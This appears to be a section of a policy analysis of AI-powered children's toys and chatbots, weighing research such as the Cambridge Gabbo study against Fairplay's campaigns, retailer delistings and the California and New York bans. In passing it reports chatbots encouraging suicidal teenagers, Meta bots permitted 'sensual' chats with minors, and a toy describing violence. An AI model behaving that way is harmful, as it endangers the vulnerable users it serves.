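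The best observations of children using AI toys come from a University of Cambridge study. Researchers filmed 14 young children playing with Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio, at London children's centers, and then interviewed each child and a parent. They kept the study small to examine the play closely, and recruited from disadvantaged areas (University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*). Gabbo sometimes contradicted the children's pretend play, which a silent toy could not do. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it replied that it couldn't open it and changed the subject. Another child told it to go to sleep, and it replied that it did not sleep, according to Spichak, in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys*.

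These failures support Linn and Franz's description of how the toy interrupts pretend play, but they don't show that children who own a Gabbo pretend less during the rest of the day. Some children also hugged and kissed the toy or said they loved it. This worried parents, but Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, said it might simply reflect a vivid imagination.

Linn and Franz's main example comes from the same study. Joshua, aged three, repeatedly asked Gabbo whether it was sad. Gabbo eventually said it felt great and asked what was on his mind. When Joshua said he was sad, Gabbo told him not to worry, called itself "a happy little bot" and suggested keeping the fun going.

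In their interpretation, Joshua first attributed his own sadness to the toy, as children often do in play, and then admitted that it was his. Gabbo ended the discussion both times, which taught him that people shouldn't talk about sadness. A therapist with a puppet could have agreed that the puppet was sad and asked Joshua what might help.

The Cambridge researchers agree that the reply may have made his sadness seem unimportant, but they add that Gabbo had misheard him, which Linn and Franz leave out. Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* (2026) explains that the toy took "I'm sad" for "you're sad", which makes its cheerful answer about itself less strange. Better speech recognition might have prevented this particular mistake.

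Jenny Gibson, who led the study with Goodacre, believes designers can do better. When a five-year-old told Gabbo "I love you", the toy responded with a reminder to follow "the guidelines provided". Gibson suggested it could instead say that it was just a toy and didn't have feelings like the child's, but that the child could give it a hug. She wanted to test even this reply with families first.

Linn and Franz reject that approach because a toy that responded well to sadness would be more compelling, so a child might take the next sad feeling to the toy instead of a parent. Better toys would therefore displace more human contact and do more harm. Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who studies people's relationships with technology, went further when she endorsed the advisory, saying that nothing could make chatbot products safe for children.

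A University of Washington study of eight children aged 6 to 11 fits part of this prediction. The children played with three Curio toys over two sessions. They were curious at first, but the toys often failed to answer harder questions, and one child complained that a toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". By the end, the children were calling the toys ugly and evil and joking about throwing them in the ocean (UW News, *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy*, 2026). Current toys may be too clumsy to hold some children's affection, a problem that better toys may not have.

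Improving a toy doesn't necessarily make it more harmful. In PIRG's tests, Miko 3 often answered difficult questions by saying that a grown-up could explain them better. A toy that understood Joshua and sent him to his mother would respond better than Gabbo did and displace less. Linn and Franz's argument is strongest against toys that improve by becoming better confidants. Whether companies will build such toys depends largely on what is profitable.

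Joshua is also a poor example if the real danger is substitution, because a toy that fails a sad child might send him back to an adult. Testing the claim would require a study of whether children with a capable talking toy confide less in the people around them.

### How a toy makes money

According to Golin, platforms collect more data and earn more advertising revenue when users spend more time on them. Toy makers, by contrast, are paid when the toy is sold, at $99 for Curio's Grok and $199 for Miko 3. Each later conversation adds to their expenses, because they typically pay an AI company to use its model. A maker with nothing else to sell would therefore make more money if the child lost interest.

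Toy companies that sell subscriptions have a different incentive from platforms that sell advertising. Miko charges $14.99 a month for extra games and videos, and its robot suggests paid content to children whether or not their parents subscribe. It also awards gems for daily play, a feature similar to the streaks that the 2022 petitioners wanted to ban. Some companion toys limit free use to 30 hours a month, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Toys*. A platform that sells advertising would be unlikely to limit a child's use, but a company that sells subscriptions might, because a child who misses a friend will ask a parent to pay, which is the kind of nagging that Linn described in 2004. The incentive argument therefore still applies to these toys, but the company profits more from the child's attachment than from the hours of play.

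The case that companies profit from the data is weaker. The advisory says that toy makers "can" use intimate data to make their products more addictive and "may" sell it to data brokers. It also warns that Curio's planned subscription would let the company aim personal sales pitches at a child, but it does not say Curio has done this. Six months later, Linn and Franz stated the motive as fact, writing that AI toys prolong children's attention "in order to collect intimate biometric data" for improving the toy, selling to marketers, or both.

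Common Sense Media found that some toys share data with third parties for purposes that include advertising, so the concern has some basis. But a privacy policy only covers what a company allows itself to do with data, so it doesn't establish why the company built the toy. Fairplay has cited no internal document from a toy maker comparable to the TikTok and Meta records that supported Golin's testimony. A voice toy also has to collect speech to answer, so the recording alone is weak evidence of motive.

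### Replies, and evidence of benefit

Toy makers have mostly responded by defending their products' safety and privacy. Curio told Veltman that it had carefully designed its guardrails and that parents could monitor conversations through an app. Miko said that facial recognition was optional, that the robot processed images without sending them to the cloud, and that parents could close a shutter over the camera. The Toy Association, which represents manufacturers, pointed to more than 100 federal safety standards and tests. These responses don't address the concern about child development, because even a perfectly secure toy that never mentioned knives would still supply the words that a child would otherwise make up for a teddy bear.

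The companies also say that their toys teach. Fairplay replies that no research supports this, which is nearly right. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* searched four databases and found only seven studies of toys for children aged five and under, with little to no evidence about effects on education, development, mental health or privacy. As with Baby Einstein, Fairplay can say with confidence that sellers have not substantiated their claims, but it has much less evidence that the toys do harm. Its advisory also understates the risks of ordinary toys when it says they have "none of the risks of AI toys", since both can have small parts that choke a child. The advisory cites Linn's own *The Case for Make Believe* on the value of pretend play.

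People who work with young children are less categorical than Fairplay. Most parents and educators in the Cambridge research thought AI toys could help children learn to communicate, although many worried about the bond children might form with them. Dana Suskind, a surgeon who works with deaf children, told Spichak that children who are anxious about reading find it easier to read to a social robot, but still have to learn to read in front of people. Murray and colleagues cite a study in which a chatbot improved elementary school students' results in English as a foreign language. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back?* raises many of the same concerns as Fairplay but says some of these products could become valuable learning tools.

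The evidence that most complicates Fairplay's position predates the current toys. In 2020 Sandra Calvert and colleagues published a study of 217 children, aged about five on average, who played a simple math game with a responsive animated character. Linn discusses it in *Who's Raising the Kids?*. Children who felt closer to the character answered faster and more accurately, so the parasocial bond that Fairplay wants companies to leave alone may be part of what helps a child learn. The result is partly a correlation, and the game taught one narrow skill. The study doesn't show whether a child should have such a character in the bedroom every night, or whether a teacher would have done better.

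For now, Fairplay advises families to avoid these products, although Linn had long argued that parents could not solve the problem just by saying no. Her May 2026 essay with Franz calls for laws on how companies market AI products and to whom, but acknowledges that these will take time and ends by asking parents to "just say no".

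## Demands on companies and lawmakers over AI, 2025 to 2026

Fairplay also asked companies and lawmakers to act on AI, so that children's safety would not depend on every family saying no. Some of its demands would keep minors away from a product altogether. Others would keep the product out of shops or schools until tests show that it is safe. One would allow sales but hold the company responsible for any harm. These remedies differ mainly in who has to prove that a product is safe or harmful.

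### Keeping minors out

In May 2025, Fairplay and more than 80 other organizations asked Meta to stop offering AI chatbots to anyone under 18. On its campaign page about Meta, Fairplay objects that the bots expose children to sexualized conversations and let adults act out sexual scenes with a bot imitating a child. To win this demand, campaigners have to persuade Meta or a legislature that AI chatbots as a category are unsuitable for minors, but they don't have to show that a chatbot harmed a particular teenager. Access would then depend only on a user's age, which is difficult to establish on a service that adults also use.

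Meta has since barred teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. Fairplay had asked for more, since Meta's rule still lets parents say yes. Others were also pressing Meta by then, and it is not clear that Fairplay's letter made any difference. In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta policy that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with minors. A senator then opened an investigation, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to Meta and other technology companies, according to Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children*.

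Fairplay made a similar demand of YouTube as part of a wider campaign, which its *Childhood Made by Humans* describes. Its letter asks the company to bar AI-generated videos from YouTube Kids. The signatories, who include Jenny Radesky and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, argue that "AI slop", meaning cheap AI-generated content, distorts children's sense of reality, overwhelms their ability to learn and captures their attention.

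This rule would apply to videos based on how they were made, regardless of content. YouTube would have to remove a careful counting lesson animated with AI but could keep a frantic toy commercial that people had filmed. The rule is easier to apply than a judgment about quality, and it might well remove a lot of low-quality videos. But the argument about child development concerns what children watch, and how a video was made is only a rough guide to its content.

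### A pause in schools

Fairplay also wants schools, from preschool through high school, to stop using generative AI products for five years. During that time, school leaders would test whether the products are safe and help pupils learn without undermining the role of teachers or becoming a means of cheating. If the products failed, schools would not use them at all.

The group supports this demand by citing teenagers who died by suicide after chatbots encouraged them. The best-known of these deaths followed long private conversations, not lessons with a teacher in the room. These deaths are a good reason to worry about an open-ended chatbot on a school laptop, but weak evidence against an AI reading tutor.

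The pause also hinders the testing it requires, because nobody can find out whether a product helps pupils learn unless some pupils use it. Schools would therefore need an exception for trials. Having school leaders do the testing is also odd, since Fairplay argued in the Baby Einstein case that sellers should have evidence for their claims.

### The letter to Amazon and eBay

Fairplay's first demand on AI toy companies was for information. In December 2025, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal questioned several toy makers, including Mattel, Miko and Curio. In January 2026, Fairplay and PIRG led more than 100 organizations and individuals in asking the companies to publish their answers to the senators (Fairplay, *100+ Experts and Organizations Urge Transparency from AI Toy Companies*, 2026).

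On November 23, 2026, Fairplay joined the British group Alliance 4 Children and more than 150 other organizations and experts in a letter asking the heads of Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys. The coalition had recently found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site and nearly 30 on its British one, according to *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition* (Verghese, 2026). Many listings had "for kids 3+" in the title but gave an age of 16 to 18 in their settings. One plush bunny marketed for children aged three and over connected to chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose terms require users to be at least 13. Several sellers advertised toys that could clone a relative's voice or track a child's "emotional growth". Most of the sellers were little-known third-party vendors.

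These findings do not show that the toys harm children's development, but a retailer can check them without waiting for research. The coalition made four requests:

- Suspend all listings of toys with built-in generative chatbots that sellers market to children under 16 or that such children are likely to use.
- Keep the toys off sale until independent tests show that they are safe, including for children's psychology, development and privacy.
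- Stop listings that present chatbots to children as friends or emotional companions, and correct contradictory age labels.
- Warn customers who have already bought the toys, and offer refunds.

The second request puts the burden of proof on the seller. This helps Fairplay, because there is little evidence either way about the toys' effects on development. However, it is hard to decide what would count as proof. A tester can find out in an afternoon whether a toy bear will tell a child where the knives are, but an effect on friendships might take years to appear. The coalition also warns that companies can change a toy's AI remotely, so its behavior may get worse after it has been tested. If so, someone would have to repeat the test after major updates.

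It is unclear whether Fairplay would accept a good result. Under the letter's terms, a toy that passed could go back on sale. But on December 4 Rachel Franz said, "There is no place for AI toys in children's lives" (quoted by Verghese, 2026, in *Breaking News*). She and Linn had already argued that better toys could do more harm because children would confide in them more. If no result would satisfy Fairplay, its demand for proof amounts to a demand for a permanent ban.

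### What the retailers did

Amazon had started removing individual toys before the letter. On November 7, Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, reported that Amazon was taking down one toy after his newspaper's enquiries. Removing toys one at a time did not work well. Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026) reports that Alliance 4 Children told the Guardian that a bunny Amazon had removed was back after 48 hours under a different seller. Amazon then removed it again.

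By December 2 Amazon was removing most AI toys for children from its American site, and it did the same in Canada. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports, citing Fairplay's list, that the toys came from eight brands, including Miko and Curio. Amazon said that brands selling AI toys "must be pre-approved and meet additional safety and privacy requirements". This resembles the coalition's second request, except that Amazon decides what is safe enough, rather than an independent tester. Franz wants Amazon to make the process public and involve child development experts.

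On December 4, eBay went further and banned toys "designed or advertised for children that connect to a companion AI chatbot" from all its sites worldwide, according to *eBay Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Children Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Neither company offered refunds in its statement.

Franz credited the coalition with "incredible results". The letter plausibly had some influence, since Amazon acted within nine days of it. But PIRG had published its new tests earlier in November, and NBC News had got a plush cat to describe rape and executions in graphic detail. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports PIRG's announcement that Amazon had removed dozens of the toys those two investigations identified. Amazon gave its explanation to PIRG, and eBay acted after the same tests. The letter was at most one of several causes, and a new California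 law may have been another.

### Bans in California and New York

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 867 on September 10, 2026. The law bans making or selling toys that include a companion chatbot from January 1, 2027, until January 1, 2031. It covers any physical product that a company designs, makes or markets for under-16s to play with (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026). A chatbot counts as a companion if it gives adaptive, human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, for example by seeming human and keeping up a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts smart speakers that do not form such relationships and video-game characters that talk only about the game.

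This definition fits the development argument better than the incentive argument because it depends on whether the toy can act as a friend, not on how the company makes money. It may also leave a loophole, since a maker could remove the toy's memory and argue that the toy no longer keeps up a relationship.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal costs and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The California Retailers Association asked lawmakers to make shops liable only if they knew that a toy broke the law, but the final text does not include that condition. That gives a large marketplace a strong reason to stop selling the whole category. Amazon has said it will not sell the toys in California once the ban begins, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*.

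The available record does not connect Fairplay to the law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 867* (2026), names the advocacy group Children Now as the sponsor and does not list Fairplay among the registered supporters. Its account of the toys relies heavily on PIRG's tests.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a five-year ban on AI chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under on November 24, the day after the coalition's letter. The ban takes effect on February 22, 2027. Each violation can cost up to $15,000 a day, according to *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026). The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026) reports that the Toy Association opposes moratoriums and would prefer a study. Lawmakers can impose a moratorium and also order a study, and an early version of the New York bill required a report within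 four years.

There is no federal law on AI toys. Axios' *Human attention is childhood's next digital divide* reported in July on a House bill that would ban toys with AI chatbots nationwide, but Congress has not passed it. In March, Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand asked the FTC to investigate whether Mattel and other toy companies were marketing AI toys unfairly and deceptively.

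Mattel announced a partnership with OpenAI in June 2025, but the first product, expected that year, did not appear. According to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (2026), OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13. That age limit would make a toy for young children difficult anyway, so the product's absence is not good evidence that campaigners stopped it.

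### A bill that leaves chatbots on sale

Fairplay also supports the People-First Chatbot Bill, which it says "does not outlaw chatbots". Fairplay compares a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails, and wants the company to be liable in the same way. Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a People-First Chatbot Act in Congress in July 2026. Their bill would also stop chatbots from implying that they are licensed professionals in health care, insurance or finance.

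Under product liability, a company can sell a product without first proving that it is safe. Anyone harmed must then show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but often doesn't have to show that the company was careless. This remedy fits the incentive argument because features that keep a teenager talking to a chatbot become less profitable if the company has to pay when the chatbot encourages the teenager to hide suicidal thoughts.

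It helps the development argument much less. A family whose son has died can point to an injury and perhaps to a record of his conversations, even if the cause is disputed. There is no such record when a six-year-old plays less inventively than she might have, and her family can't know what she would have been like without the toy.

The bill can therefore coexist with keeping AI toys off the market. Lawsuits could address sudden, visible injuries from chatbots in general, while tests or bans could protect small children from slower harms that would be hard to prove in court. Fairplay's comparison with carmakers allows for both, since carmakers must meet safety standards before a sale and pay for defects afterwards. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) also supports combining remedies. It distinguishes between missing guardrails, business models built on engagement, and damage to social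 development, and argues that regulation must address all three.

The demand to Meta is harder to reconcile with the bill. A 17-year-old would lose access to Meta's chatbots but could keep using a competitor's, with only a right to sue if something went wrong. Fairplay could justify the difference by pointing to Meta's record, but then it would be objecting to Meta's chatbots in particular, not to chatbots for teenagers.

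### The case against bans

Ambrose argues that lawmakers reflexively try to protect children from every new technology, and that they are now applying failed social media rules to chatbots. These rules include age checks for everyone, content restrictions and outright bans. By August 2026 state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills, which Ambrose fears will create a patchwork that burdens companies without making children much safer. ITIF also objects to loose definitions. Its *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) complained that a federal bill about AI companions would also have covered ChatGPT and Siri.

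Instead, Ambrose wants parents to be able to mark a device once as a child's, so that apps can recognize the user as a minor without collecting more personal data. Ambrose also wants companies to offer better parental controls and direct suicidal users to crisis services, and Congress to fund more research.

Ambrose's case is stronger against the Meta demand than against a ban on toys. To exclude teenagers from a general service, a company has to find out which users are teenagers, and some of them may lose something useful. One in eight American adolescents uses chatbots for mental-health advice, and more than 122 million Americans live in areas short of mental-health professionals. These figures show a need, but not that the advice is good. By contrast, a shop can stop selling a toy labeled "3+" without checking any child's age, and three-year-olds do not use plush toys as a substitute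 for therapists.

Ambrose and Fairplay disagree less than the phrase "moral panic" suggests. Ambrose accepts that chatbots have contributed to deaths and serious injuries. Ambrose also objects to features that exploit children's inability to recognize manipulation, such as rewards for logging in every day or a companion that acts sad when a user stays away. Fairplay opposed the same kinds of features in its 2022 petition. But Ambrose would let parents switch them off, while Fairplay would ban them for minors. A single setting for the whole device would address part of Fairplay's complaint about scattered controls, but parents would still have to know about it and use it.

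Other critics of bans want stronger rules than Ambrose does. Common Sense Media's *Protecting Kids in the AI Era* argues that technology is too persuasive for families to manage through personal responsibility alone. It calls for laws that require guardrails across the industry while keeping technology's benefits. Unlike a ban, this approach leaves room for AI made for children. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objects that California's ban discourages investment in safer toys because it applies regardless of a maker's safety measures. A company that fixed every fault PIRG found still could not sell a companion toy there before 2031.

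Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote the law, says the pause gives California time to write proper protections. That would be a good reason for a temporary ban, but the law does not require anyone to write those protections. If the legislature does nothing, the ban will end in 2031 and the toys can return under whatever rules exist then.

Dana Suskind, the surgeon who saw some value in social robots for anxious readers, holds a position between these camps. She told Axios that AI could crowd out human attention as processed food crowds out better food, and that children whose parents have the least time would suffer most. But she does not want parents to keep children away from AI entirely, because she thinks it can help when an adult is present. She still joined the coalition that wrote to Amazon and eBay. Her views are consistent with keeping toys off sale until they pass independent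 tests, but not with Franz's claim that the toys have no place in children's lives.
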